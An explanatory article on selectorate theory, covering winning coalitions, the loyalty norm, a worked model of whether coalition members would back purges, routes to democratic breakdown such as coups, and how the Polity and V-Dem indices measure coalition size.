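# Winning coalition size and the stability of democracy under selectorate theory

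## What do selectorate theorists mean by a winning coalition?

Selectorate theory is an account of how rulers stay in power and how the need to stay there shapes what they do. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed it in the late 1990s. They compare governments by how many people have a say in choosing the leader and how many of those people the leader has to keep satisfied. They use these two numbers to predict corruption, taxation, war, economic growth and how long rulers last. They also infer that democracy becomes permanent once the leader depends on enough people. This inference is bold because many democracies have collapsed, and judging it requires care about what the two numbers count.

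### Residents, selectorate, coalition, leader

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide any country into four groups, each inside the one before. The residents (N) are everyone who lives there. The selectorate (S) consists of the residents who have a say in choosing the leader and some prospect of becoming essential supporters. The other residents are the disenfranchised. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The leader (L) may be one person or a small leadership group.

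Membership in the selectorate depends on different qualifications in different countries, such as noble birth, military rank, party membership or citizenship. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) give a medieval example in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*. When Richard I of England died in April 1199, 197 barons and the pope had to choose among three candidates for the throne, and those 198 people were the whole selectorate.

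A leader's winning coalition is the group of supporters who can bring the leader down if enough of them defect and the leader cannot quickly replace them. Its members also receive rewards that nobody else gets. The word "coalition" is slightly misleading because it suggests an alliance of parties, whereas members need not know one another, hold office or agree about anything. The coalition can be much smaller than the selectorate. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult had a vote and nearly all belonged to the selectorate, but almost none belonged to the coalition, because Hussein's survival depended on the Republican Guard and a clan of his kinsmen.

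The definition is loosest in cases like this one, where an ordinary Iraqi counts as a member of the selectorate only because he or she had some chance, however tiny, of rising to influence. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of the theory, questions whether the selectorate or the winning coalition is a useful concept for authoritarian systems where formal institutions for changing leaders are absent or do not matter.

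The theorists assume that leaders want first to keep office and then to have as much government money as possible to spend as they choose. They also assume, for simplicity, that every member of the selectorate carries equal weight. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, the 2003 book that sets out the theory at length, they accept that reducing all institutions to the sizes of the selectorate and the winning coalition sacrifices detail and precision. They hope to gain one simple structure that covers kings, generals, party bosses and presidents.

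Familiar types of regime differ in the size of the winning coalition, the size of the selectorate, and the ratio between the two. The figures below are invented examples for a country with ten million adults.

| Regime | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | W/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 200 nobles | 60 | 0.30 |
| Military junta | 50 senior officers | 20 | 0.40 |
| One-party state with rigged elections | 10,000,000 adults | 2,000 | 0.0002 |
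| Democracy with a directly elected president | 10,000,000 adults | 5,000,000 | 0.50 |

A one-party state and a democracy can have the same selectorate and even the same written election law. They differ in the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power.

Most large-coalition regimes are democracies, but a large coalition is not the definition of democracy, a word that people usually take to include independent courts, a free press and civil liberties. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues deliberately leave these out of their definition of a large coalition because they want to explain them as policies that leaders adopt when they depend on many people. The drawback is that if a country loses some of its press freedom while its leader still needs the same number of voters, the theory has to treat the loss as a change in policy rather than in institutions.

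### Private goods for the few, public goods for the many

Leaders keep their supporters loyal with two kinds of reward. Private goods, such as money, posts, monopolies and exemptions from the law, go only to members of the coalition. Public goods, such as security, the rule of law and public health, benefit everyone, including the leader's enemies.

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) use simple arithmetic to show why coalition size determines a leader's mix of public and private goods. A leader has $1,000, which she can spend on a public good worth $20 to every person in the country or divide among the supporters she needs. If she needs ten supporters, each can receive $100, so they much prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, each would receive only $10, so they prefer the public good. At fifty supporters,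 the two options are worth the same to each. The leader's best choice changes solely because she has to divide the money among more people.

Most real policies mix public and private goods. The 2002 article takes an example from the political scientist Robert Bates, who described how many African governments made state marketing boards the only legal buyers of crops and paid farmers less than the world price. The same governments then offered cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, whereas subsidies let officials choose which farmers to help. The theory's prediction is therefore about the proportion of public to private goods. The Soviet Union had a small coalition and provided free health care and schooling. That alone does not refute the theory, but it shows that small-coalition governments can supply public goods on a large scale.

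The theorists' favourite illustration is Leopold II, king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personal ruler of the Congo from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he depended on the support of an elected government, and he backed public works, legal protection for women and children, and wider suffrage. In the Congo, a country of tens of millions, he depended only on the Force Publique, an armed force of fewer than 20,000 men and 400 European officers, and he ran the territory on slave labour. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimate that possibly as many as ten million people died. Leopold's character cannot fully explain the contrast, because the same man ruled both countries. But the countries differed in more than coalition size. Leopold ruled the Congolese as a distant colonial owner, and racial contempt would predict much of the same contrast.

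### Why a small W/S makes supporters loyal

The size of the winning coalition determines what supporters receive. How much a leader must spend to keep their support depends on the ratio of coalition size to selectorate size (W/S), which the theorists connect with a "loyalty norm".

A rival trying to lure away one of the leader's supporters can promise to spend the entire budget in his first year, because he has nothing to lose, but he cannot make a believable promise about later years. Once in power, he will find out whom he likes and trusts (the theorists call this preference affinity) and rebuild his coalition from those people. The supporter who helped him has only a W/S chance of being included, and so a 1 − W/S chance of losing private goods permanently. The sitting leader has already chosen the people she prefers, so her supporters know she wants to keep them.

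That difference lets her pay less than the rival offers and pocket the rest. If rewards consist only of private goods, each valued at its cash amount, the condition for loyalty in the 2002 model reduces to a short formula for the share of revenue that the leader must spend:

share spent = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S)

Here δ is the weight that supporters give to next year's rewards relative to this year's. With δ at 0.9, the leader of the one-party state in the table must spend about 10 percent of revenue, the king 14, the junta 16 and the democratic president 18. The gap widens when the model includes public goods. Supporters then risk less by changing sides, because they still benefit from those goods if the new leader drops them.

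As Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, the formula also yields the odd result that patience leaves supporters worse off. When δ is 0.5, the one-party leader has to spend half of the revenue instead of a tenth, because supporters who care mostly about this year find the rival's first-year offer harder to resist.

The same reasoning explains why dictators allow universal suffrage. Giving everyone a vote in a rigged election enlarges the selectorate without changing the size of the coalition. Each general and party secretary then has more potential replacements, and so more reason to stay loyal. The argument is weaker where supporters have power of their own. Any new ruler would need the support of a general whose division will follow him anywhere, so that general's chance of being in the next coalition is higher than W/S.

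### How many voters does a prime minister need?

In some democracies, a leader needs the support of far fewer than half the voters. The 2003 book works through the case of a two-party parliament with single-member districts, where whoever gets the most votes in a district takes its seat.

In a parliament elected from 100 single-seat districts of 1,000 voters each, a prime minister needs a majority of the seats, which is 51. To win a seat, her party's candidate needs a majority in that district, which is 501 votes. She therefore needs 51 × 501 = 25,551 of the 100,000 voters, or about a quarter, because she needs about half of the voters in about half of the districts. She could still govern if her party won no votes in the other 49 districts. With three parties of nearly equal strength, 334 votes can win a district, so she needs only about 17 percent of all voters.

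W is the smallest number of supporters with which a leader can hold office under the rules, and a leader's actual vote may well exceed it. No party spreads its votes efficiently enough to win with only a quarter, and winning parties collect far more. Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that one could also put his winning coalition at just over 38 percent, enough to beat George Bush. The theorists have been less clear about proportional representation, in which parties win seats according to their share of the vote. In the main text of the 2003 book, they put the coalition in many such systems well below a quarter, but in a note they expect party-list systems to behave like those with directly elected presidents, which have larger coalitions.

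Bloc voting can further reduce the size of the winning coalition. In many Indian constituencies, and in Mexico under the long rule of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), local patrons could deliver whole groups of voters. A leader in that position has to satisfy a small number of patrons.

A larger winning coalition (W) stops helping once it reaches about half of the selectorate (S). Suppose the rules required 80 of 100 selectors to install a new leader. The incumbent could then survive with 21 loyal people, enough to block any rival, and would look after those 21. In the 2002 model, the predictions about public goods therefore reverse once W passes half of S. In most established democracies, a "large" coalition thus means between a quarter and a half of the electorate, which is a wide range.

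### From the first articles to *The Dictator's Handbook*

Scholars writing about authoritarian politics used the word "selectorate" before the theory existed. The four theorists turned it into a general variable in two 1999 articles. In *Policy Failure and Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) tested the idea on more than 2,700 leaders from all states between 1816 and 1990. They found that a large winning coalition was associated with faster economic growth and shorter tenure, and a large selectorate with longer tenure. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) applied the same reasoning to war, arguing that leaders with large coalitions put more resources into winning because they depend on successful policy.

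The 2002 article presented a full mathematical model, and *The Logic of Political Survival* followed in 2003 with proofs, statistics and case studies. Randall Holcombe, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, found it persuasive overall but noted that the theorists sometimes seemed to explain after the fact why history fitted their model. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith rewrote the theory for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), which calls members of the winning coalition "essentials" and the wider selectorate "interchangeables". They have since added revolutions and coups to the model, most recently in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022).

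### Leaders fall, regimes last

Readers of the theory easily confuse the survival of a leader in office with the survival of a regime, meaning the rules by which a country chooses and removes its leaders. Large coalitions are supposed to shorten a leader's time in office and help the regime last longer.

Democratic leaders keep their jobs on average about half as long as autocrats. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that nearly half of democratic leaders were out of office within about a year of taking it, compared with a third of autocrats. A quarter of autocrats lasted more than eight years, but virtually no democratic leaders did. The two kinds of leader also stay in office for different reasons. The 2001 article compares leaders who delivered peace and rapid growth with leaders who presided over a thriving black market, a sign of private favours. Among leaders with small coalitions,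 those with a black market had a 10 percent chance of lasting at least 19 years, while the good performers had a 10 percent chance of lasting at least 13.5. Among leaders with large coalitions, the equivalent figures were 8 years for those with a black market and 12.5 for the good performers.

These numbers fit the theory but don't quite test its mechanism. In the 2002 model the incumbent never loses, so the prediction about tenure comes from a further assumption. The theorists hypothesize that leaders who spend less on their supporters keep a reserve they can use to buy loyalty in a crisis. Term limits and fixed election dates also shorten democratic leaders' time in office, whatever the size of the coalition.

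Regime survival differs from leader survival, because a leader can lose office while the rules for choosing leaders stay the same. When Bush lost to Clinton, the United States changed presidents but kept its rules for choosing them. The reverse also happens. In much of postcolonial Africa, independence movements set up democracies, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that almost all of them quickly switched to rigged elections. A founding leader who stayed in office through such a switch outlasted the democracy. Frequent turnover of leaders is therefore not evidence that a democracy is unstable, nor is a president's long tenure evidence that the constitution is safe.

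Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that democracy lasts once the winning coalition is large enough that its members gain nothing from making it smaller. But leaders do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, whatever the coalition's current size, so an elected leader is always a danger to the system that elected her.

### Breakdown and its routes

Democratic breakdown, the event that would refute a claim that democracy is permanent, is a country's fall by any route below the minimum standard of democracy (roughly, elections that decide who governs and that the government can lose). Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of democracy that may or may not end in breakdown. A government that packs the courts and bullies newspapers, but then loses an election and leaves office, has caused backsliding but not breakdown.

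Coups and incumbent takeovers are the two routes to democratic breakdown that matter most for the theory. A coup is an attempt by insiders, usually soldiers or officials, to seize executive power illegally. Coups can fail, and many occur in dictatorships. In an incumbent takeover, the elected leader removes the checks on his or her own power until elections no longer threaten it. A takeover often looks like backsliding for years, and observers may agree only afterwards on when democracy broke down. Foreign conquest and revolution can also end a democracy.

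Both main routes, a coup and a takeover by the sitting leader, replace a large coalition with a small one. After a successful coup, the new ruler needs the officers who put him in power and no longer needs the voters. In a takeover, the leader stays and comes to depend on loyal judges, police chiefs and party officials instead of voters. She may then shrink the winning coalition further by removing members, which is called a purge. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect purges especially where a leader fears a coup. They argue that most coups insiders contemplate never happen because the leader acts first, so counts of actual coups understate how much the threat of one shapes a regime.

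## Why would members of a large coalition defend democracy?

Leaders would always rather depend on fewer people, so a democracy lasts only if somebody stops them from shrinking the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect the leader's own supporters to do this. They argue that supporters in a large enough coalition live better than they would in a slightly smaller one, so they will abandon a leader who tries to shrink it. They base this argument on the formal model in their 2008 article, which calculates how much a leader must spend to stay in office at each coalition size.

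### The challenger's offer

In the model, a leader buys a quantity g of a public good at a price of p per unit and gives each of the W coalition members an amount z of private goods. The total cost is pg + Wz, and the leader keeps the remaining revenue.

At the start of each period, the leader proposes a coalition and a mix of goods. A challenger then proposes his own mix and a coalition of the same size, which must include at least one of the leader's current supporters. The members of the selectorate choose between the leader and the challenger. If even one member of the leader's coalition sides with the challenger, the leader loses office.

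The challenger's best opening bid is to spend all the revenue, keeping nothing for himself and dividing it between public and private goods in the way that is worth most to a coalition of size W. The value of this bid is B. It lasts only one period, because he will later rebuild his coalition around his own favourites. The model treats every ranking of favourites as equally likely, so each of his initial supporters has a W/S chance of keeping a place. The sitting leader's supporters already have their places and expect private goods for as long as she rules.

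To survive, the leader must therefore offer a package that meets this condition:

value of g + value of z + [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × value of z ≥ B

As before, δ is the weight supporters give to the next period relative to this one. The first two terms are what a supporter receives now. The third is what a supporter would expect to lose later by changing sides, which is the private goods of all future periods multiplied by the chance, 1 − W/S, that the challenger would drop them. Because supporters fear that loss, the leader can pay less than B, and she chooses the cheapest package that still meets the condition.

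Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, call this edge over rivals the incumbency advantage and describe what weakens it. A new leader has little of it because she may still replace the people who brought her to power, just as a rival might. A dying leader loses it because she cannot reward anyone after her death. If she will live to the next period with probability h, a supporter's chance of keeping a place falls from near certainty to h + (1 − h) × W/S. As h approaches zero, she can promise no more than any rival. The Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 were both chronically ill, and both fell to mass uprisings that their supporters did little to suppress.

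In a large coalition, even a healthy, established leader has only a small advantage over challengers. Supporters who change sides have a good chance of a place in the next leader's coalition, and most of their rewards are public goods that they would enjoy anyway. A democratic leader can therefore lose office over a recession that a dictator would survive. This weak loyalty also helps protect democracy, because supporters who lose little by changing leaders can more easily desert one who threatens their places in the coalition.

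### What leaders, supporters and outsiders want

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compare results across different coalition and selectorate sizes to find which institutions each group would choose. Leaders want a small coalition and a large selectorate, which make supporters less expensive to keep and easier to replace. People outside the coalition want a large coalition and a small selectorate. They receive only public goods, and a leader who depends on a large share of the selectorate spends more of the revenue and puts a larger share of that spending into public goods.

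Coalition members have mixed interests in shrinking the coalition. In a smaller coalition, fewer people share the private goods. But if the selectorate stays the same size, each member also becomes easier to replace, and the leader can spend less to keep members loyal. Members would do best with a small coalition drawn from a small selectorate, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) remark that members particularly like juntas and monarchies.

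The 2008 article gives a numerical example in which all 10,000 residents belong to the selectorate. As the coalition grows from almost nothing, its members' welfare drops sharply because more people share the private goods. Welfare is lowest at W = 377, less than 4 percent of the selectorate. It then slowly rises again because the leader has to spend more to keep supporters who have less to fear from a change of leader. In this example, any recognisable democracy would have a coalition far larger than 377.

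Below a coalition size of 377, members who were sure of their places would welcome a smaller coalition. At large sizes, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect members to oppose a reduction, because their welfare rises as the coalition grows. In 2022 they wrote that the curve provides a foundation for "democratic permanency past a coalition-size cut-point". They offered it as an explanation for the finding of the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi that transitions to democracy become permanent in sufficiently wealthy countries.

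### A worked case

A simpler version of the model makes the claim easy to check by hand. The calculations below apply the theorists' equations to invented numbers, so the results are not published figures. The government has a fixed revenue R, the public good costs p = 100 per unit, the selectorate has S = 1,000 members and δ is 0.5. A person's welfare is √g + √z, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before.

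The challenger spends all of R on the best mix for W supporters, which gives each of them √(R(W + p)/(pW)). When δ is 0.5, δ/(1 − δ) equals 1 and the leader's condition becomes √g + k√z ≥ √(R(W + p)/(pW)), where k = 2 − W/S. The factor k measures how much more private goods are worth when they come from the sitting leader. It is close to 2 in a tiny coalition and falls to 1 when the coalition includes the whole selectorate.

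The leader meets the condition most cheaply when √g/√z = W/p, so she supplies relatively more of the public good as W grows. Putting that ratio into the condition gives a member's welfare in each period:

welfare = √(R(W + p)/(pW)) × (W + p)/(W + kp)

The first part is the challenger's bid, and the second is the fraction of that bid's value that the leader must provide. The table gives welfare in units of √R. An outsider's welfare is √g alone.

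| Coalition size (W) | Member's welfare | Outsider's welfare | Revenue the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.016 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.106 | 0.035 | 63% |
| 150 | 0.096 | 0.058 | 44% |
| 500 | 0.101 | 0.084 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.105 | no outsiders | 0% |

As the coalition grows, the leader does steadily worse and outsiders do steadily better, while members do worse at first and then recover a little. The last row is a limiting case, since hardly any real constitution makes a leader depend on everybody. Members also prefer juntas in these calculations. With ten supporters, cutting the selectorate from 1,000 people to 50 raises each member's welfare from 0.175 to 0.192, because the leader has fewer people to replace them with.

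When δ is 0.5, the turning point in this version, where members' welfare is lowest, is at W = 2pS/(S + 3p), which is about 154 here. With p = 200 and S = 10,000, the values in the theorists' own example, the formula gives 377, as they report. Their example lets tax revenue grow with public goods, but with their production function, that only rescales members' welfare and adds a constant, so the turning point doesn't move.

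The formula also shows that what counts as "large enough" depends on the price of public goods, p, relative to the size of the selectorate, S. A prime minister who needs the support of a quarter of the selectorate is past the turning point only if p is less than a fifth of S. If public goods cost more than that, her supporters are still on the downward part of the curve, and those sure of their places would gain from a small purge. p is hard to estimate for a real country, because governments provide many public goods at very different costs.

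### Would anyone in a coalition of 500 back a purge?

In the worked example, if a leader with 500 supporters dropped 50 of them, welfare would fall from 0.1011 to 0.1005 for the 450 who stay and to 0.082 for the 50 who go. Only the leader would gain, because her share of revenue would rise from 15 to 17 percent. So far, the example supports the theorists.

But a purge to ten people would give those who stay 0.175 instead of 0.101, a gain of 73 percent. Anyone certain of a place would do better in a coalition of fewer than 68 people than in one of 500. Even if the coalition began as the entire selectorate, a purge to 50 would leave the survivors slightly better off. In the theorists' own example, leaving revolt aside, a member with a guaranteed place also does better in a coalition of fewer than about 120 people than in any larger one, up to all 10,000.

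Once a coalition grows beyond the turning point, small purges no longer appeal to the people who would survive them, but sufficiently deep purges still do. A coalition that has passed the turning point can therefore still be reduced.

Supporters block a deep purge because they do not know who would survive it. If ten of the 500 are to stay and all have an equal chance, each member has a 2 percent chance of keeping a place. The public goods that a coalition of ten produces are certain and worth 0.016 to the member, and the small chance of private goods adds 0.003. The expected total of 0.019 is less than a fifth of present welfare, so the member opposes the purge. A member would need to be about 54 percent sure of staying to support it. With only ten places, at most 18 of the 500 could be that confident and be right on average.

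The same fear also protects small coalitions. If a leader with 50 supporters drops five at random, a member's expected welfare falls from 0.106 to 0.101, so members oppose that purge too. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge that supporters on average oppose purges even below the turning point, because a member loses far more by being dropped than they would gain by staying in a smaller coalition. So uncertainty about who will be dropped cannot by itself explain why democracy would be permanent while dictatorships keep changing.

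Coalition size mainly changes the incentives of the leader's favourites, who know they are safe. They gain when she drops five others from a coalition of 50, and may help her do it, but they lose when she drops 50 from a coalition of 500. To make them willing helpers in the larger coalition, she has to offer to drop more than 430 people at once, which is harder to arrange and to hide. This is an obstacle, but the favourites have only a slight reason to resist the smaller cut of 50. It lowers their welfare by 0.6 percent, and the risk of losing a job or going to prison for opposing the leader could easily outweigh that.

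The answer also depends heavily on patience. If δ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, a member of a coalition of ten receives only 0.036, compared with 0.063 in a coalition of 500 and 0.105 when everyone belongs. Patient supporters fear exclusion so much that a leader with a small coalition can pay them very little. A member of the coalition of 500 would then have no reason to prefer a coalition of three or more people in the lower range, which makes the permanence claim look far stronger.

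But the length of a period matters as much as people's patience. A weight of 0.9 per year falls to about 0.66 over a four-year term. At that weight, members who survive a purge that cuts the coalition to ten are again better off than before, with 0.122 compared to 0.095. The theorists used 0.5 in their example but did not specify how many years it covered.

### Knowing who is safe, and acting in time

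The defence of a large coalition therefore depends on supporters being unsure of their own places and able to remove the leader before she acts, and either condition can fail.

In the 2003 version of the theory, supporters know exactly where they stand in the leader's ranking. The lowest-ranked supporter would defect at the first sign of a purge, and in the model one defection is enough to bring the leader down. In the 2008 version, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith consider what happens if supporters know only that they are among the leader's top W. The leader then has good reason to tell each supporter that he or she is a favourite, and supporters know this, so they cannot believe her.

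Supporters may become more certain as time passes. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, drop the assumption that a leader discovers all her favourites as soon as she takes office. In their model she starts out liking a proportion a of the people around her but does not know which ones. In each period she has a probability q of recognising any supporter she dislikes, and she replaces those she recognises. After t periods, the risk that a given supporter loses his or her place is

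risk = q(1 − a)(1 − q)^t / [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^t]

If the leader likes half the people and recognises a disliked one 20 percent of the time, a supporter's risk of being purged in a given period is 10 percent at the start, 5 percent after five periods and 2 percent after ten. These purges replace members without shrinking the coalition, so the formula does not give the odds of surviving a large cut in its size. It does suggest that the longer a leader rules, the better her remaining supporters can judge whether she will keep them, and some may become confident enough to help her remove the others. Melnick and colleagues suggest that term limits may exist because leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay. Term limits would also prevent supporters from becoming so sure of their places.

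In practice, too, purges are selective. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied dictators who seized power in coups that changed the regime, and argue that costs and benefits determine whom these dictators purge. Supporters who can weigh them as well as the dictator can will have a better estimate of their risk than 2 percent, and some will conclude that they are safe.

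Removing the leader in time is harder in a democracy than in the model, where one defector topples her immediately and without penalty. A democratic leader's coalition may contain millions of voters who do not know one another, have no effect if they defect alone, and get their chance only at the next election. Legislators and party officials can act sooner, but they are few, and the leader may be able to promise them places in the smaller coalition, which would put them in the same position as the favourites in the worked case.

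A more basic limitation is that the leader in the 2008 model cannot choose to shrink the coalition. W and S stay fixed unless a revolution succeeds, and the leader and the challenger compete over spending. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith calculate everyone's welfare at each coalition size and then reason about who would support a move from one size to another. That reasoning is sensible, but the model does not prove that democracy is permanent. That conclusion rests on a separate argument about whether members learn of a purge in time to defect, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith accept that members may not. They write that a leader who wants to purge supporters must do it as a fait accompli, so that they find out too late to defect.

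### Baghdad, July 1979

Their example of a leader who succeeded with a fait accompli is Saddam Hussein. He became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979, after his predecessor retired, allegedly because of ill health. Six days later Hussein called the government's leaders to the headquarters of the ruling Baath Party and had the meeting filmed. He announced that he had discovered a plot against him, which most observers believe he invented. Then he named the 68 supposed plotters one at a time and told each to leave the room.

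As the people in the hall understood what was happening, those named grew increasingly reluctant to leave, and armed guards had to escort them out. The regime later executed 22 of them. The men who remained were frightened at first, but cheered Hussein vigorously once they realised that the purge was over and they had survived. He distributed the film widely within Iraq.

In the model's terms, Hussein removed both of his supporters' defences. Nobody in the room knew that a purge was coming, so they could not defect beforehand. By the time they knew, guards were at the door, and each name he read out improved the prospects of everyone he had not yet named. The survivors then belonged to a smaller coalition, which was to their advantage.

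Hussein's case shows that a leader can carry out a purge that most of the coalition would have opposed in advance. It is weaker evidence about democracies, because his coalition was already small and he could assemble its leading members in one hall. An elected leader cannot do that with a majority of voters, but she can do something similar to the judges, officers and party officials whose cooperation she needs to stop depending on voters.

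In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth treats purges as a way for a leader to reduce elites' ability to remove her in a coup. On this view, a purge saves the leader money and also weakens the people best placed to resist the next purge. The welfare curve leaves out this second effect.

### The dangerous middle

The supporters' calculations change again when people outside the coalition might rebel. In the 2008 model, public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly make it easier for discontented citizens to organise a revolt, but they also reduce discontent.

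In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, revolt is a threat only when the winning coalition (W) has between 39 and 662 members. With fewer than 39, the leader provides so few public goods, such as the freedom to organise, that an uprising would probably fail. With more than 662, she provides so many that citizens do not want to revolt.

A leader in this middle range must change her policy to prevent a revolt. She can cut public goods to the level that a leader with 39 supporters would provide, which makes organising harder, or raise them to the level that a leader with 662 would provide, which removes the grievance. In the example, she prefers to cut them when her winning coalition (W) has fewer than 494 members and to raise them when it has more. Free resources such as oil income make cutting more attractive.

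Cutting public goods also makes a purge easier to carry out. Coalition members are already worse off because of the cuts, so those who keep their places have more to gain from a smaller coalition. Outsiders have no reason to object either, because within that range the leader gives them the same meagre public goods whatever the size of the coalition. The threat of revolt can therefore weaken resistance to a smaller coalition among the people who would normally oppose it. To escape this, a democracy would need a coalition of more than 662 members rather than just more than 377, although that is still less than 7 percent of a selectorate of 10,000.

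The 2008 model treats revolution as the only threat from outside the rules. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) adds coups, as well as sudden changes in the leader's health, the economy and government revenue. In its model, the leader can respond with purges, democratisation, more public goods or more private benefits. Its central result is that when one way of losing office becomes more likely, the others do too.

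Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) explain that a leader's supporters take on the burden of suppressing an uprising because they expect her to keep rewarding them. If they doubt that she will last, they may stand aside, join the uprising or depose her themselves. Protesters are more likely to rebel if they expect the supporters to stand aside, and a likely rebellion gives supporters another reason to doubt the leader's future.

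In Algeria and Sudan in 2019, insiders removed Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir after weeks of mass protest. Removing them weakened the protests and helped the insiders keep their positions. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite through an economic collapse. They turned on him only when his health was failing and they feared that his wife would succeed him.

A leader who mainly fears the public does best to enlarge the coalition and become more accountable, but fear of a coup leads her to purge the coalition. When both dangers are high, she has to guess which is greater, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect institutions to change greatly in one direction or the other.

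Under the theory, the risk of coups is highest when the coalition's size is near the turning point, where members are worst off and would gain if the coalition became either smaller or larger. *Coups*, a 2025 article that extends the theory, also lists a coalition near the size of minimum welfare among the structural conditions that make a coup likely, and describes such coalitions as small or intermediate. In *Three Roads to a Coup*, Smith distinguishes between motives for coups. Some elites act to prevent a revolution that would take away their privileges. In other cases, supporters act because the leader has given them too little and they expect a successor to give them more.

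Large coalitions should therefore see few coups, but coups remain possible in the model. Coup plotters are sure of a place in the new coalition at first, whereas ordinary members who back a purge risk being excluded. In the worked case, suppose ten members of the coalition of 500 seize power for a new leader who will need only ten supporters. He spends the whole revenue on them in the first period, and each receives 0.332. After that he picks his ten favourites from the selectorate of 1,000, so each plotter has a 1 percent chance of staying in the coalition.

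When the discount factor δ is 0.5, a successful coup is worth 0.349 to a plotter over all periods, while remaining in the large coalition is worth 0.202. Plotters therefore gain from attempting a coup if they think it has at least a 58 percent chance of success and expect to get nothing if it fails, even though the new leader will almost certainly drop them. When δ is 0.9, a successful coup is worth 0.36 and remaining in the large coalition is worth 0.63, so they don't attempt one.

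## How is the size of a winning coalition measured?

To test directly whether democracy becomes permanent once the winning coalition is large enough, researchers would have to place real countries above or below the turning point. But nobody knows how many supporters a given president or general needs to stay in power, and no dataset records the number. Researchers instead infer from a country's institutions whether its leader depends on many people or few.

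The theorists have published two indices of coalition size, both running from 0 to 1. The first appeared in *The Logic of Political Survival* in 2003. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replaced it in 2022 with an index that uses more detailed data.

### Four points from Polity

The older index relies mainly on Polity, a dataset that scores countries' political institutions year by year back to 1800. A country earns one point for each of these features:

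- a civilian government, as opposed to a military or mixed military and civilian one
- competitive selection of the chief executive, which rules out heredity and rigged, unopposed elections
- open recruitment, meaning that the post is not reserved for a hereditary line
- a competitive party system, for which a country needs Polity's top score of 5 on political competition

W is the total divided by four, so it can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The points measure coalition size indirectly. A junta answers to a few officers, so civilian rule suggests a larger coalition. Parties that compete year after year presumably have some chance of sharing power. The table shows how the rules apply to Britain and China in 2000.

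| Feature | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian government | 1 | 1 |
| Competitive selection of the executive | 1 | 0 |
| Open recruitment | 1 | 1 |
| Competitive party system | 1 | 0 |
| W (total divided by four) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Polity classifies selection by a party elite as open because the leader does not have to come from a ruling family, so China gets the point for open recruitment. The index ranks countries roughly and does not count the members of a coalition, so China's score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the selectorate can bring down the Communist Party's general secretary.

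Britain's score of 1 is also not a literal measure of coalition size, since a prime minister in a two-party system needs the support of only about a quarter of the voters. A directly elected president who needs half of them also scores 1. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of the theory on the forum LessWrong, points out that parliamentary systems should differ in coalition size according to the 2003 book, but that the book's tests do not distinguish between them.

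The index doesn't measure the right to vote either. When Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections in 1971, the electorate roughly doubled, and so did the number of votes needed for a majority. Switzerland already had Polity's highest democracy score, and its W stayed at 1. At the other end of the party-system scale, a small difference in score can change W a great deal. Polity has scored Turkey and many other countries 4 for political competition, which adds nothing to W.

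The book measures the selectorate even more roughly, by whether a country has a legislature and whether voters elect it, which gives three possible values. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, report that W and W/S, as the book measures them, are almost perfectly correlated (0.99). Data this coarse cannot test the loyalty norm (W/S) separately from coalition size (W).

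### Four scales from V-Dem

The 2022 index uses V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts to rate political institutions in nearly every country since 1789. A statistical model combines the ratings and allows for some experts being stricter than others. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith chose four components:

- the autonomy of the authority that runs elections
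- the autonomy of opposition parties from the regime
- how few barriers stand in the way of political parties
- how far the regime avoids closed succession, in which power passes within a family, the army or a ruling party

V-Dem rates hereditary, military and party rule separately. For closed succession, the index takes the highest of the three ratings and reverses its sign, so that a general doesn't look open merely because he is not a king. The four components then go through three steps:

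standardised score = (country's score − average score) / standard deviation

w = sum of the four standardised scores / 4

W = (w − lowest w) / (highest w − lowest w)

The first step puts the components on a common scale by measuring how far a country lies from the average across all countries and years. The second gives each component equal weight. The third rescales the result so that the lowest case in the data gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

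Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has standardised scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.9. If the lowest average in the data is −2.0 and the highest is 1.5, then W is 2.9/3.5, or 0.83. If the president then fills the election authority with loyalists and that component falls from 1.0 to −1.0, W drops to 0.69. On the older index the country could easily keep its full score, because none of the four points depends directly on who runs the elections.

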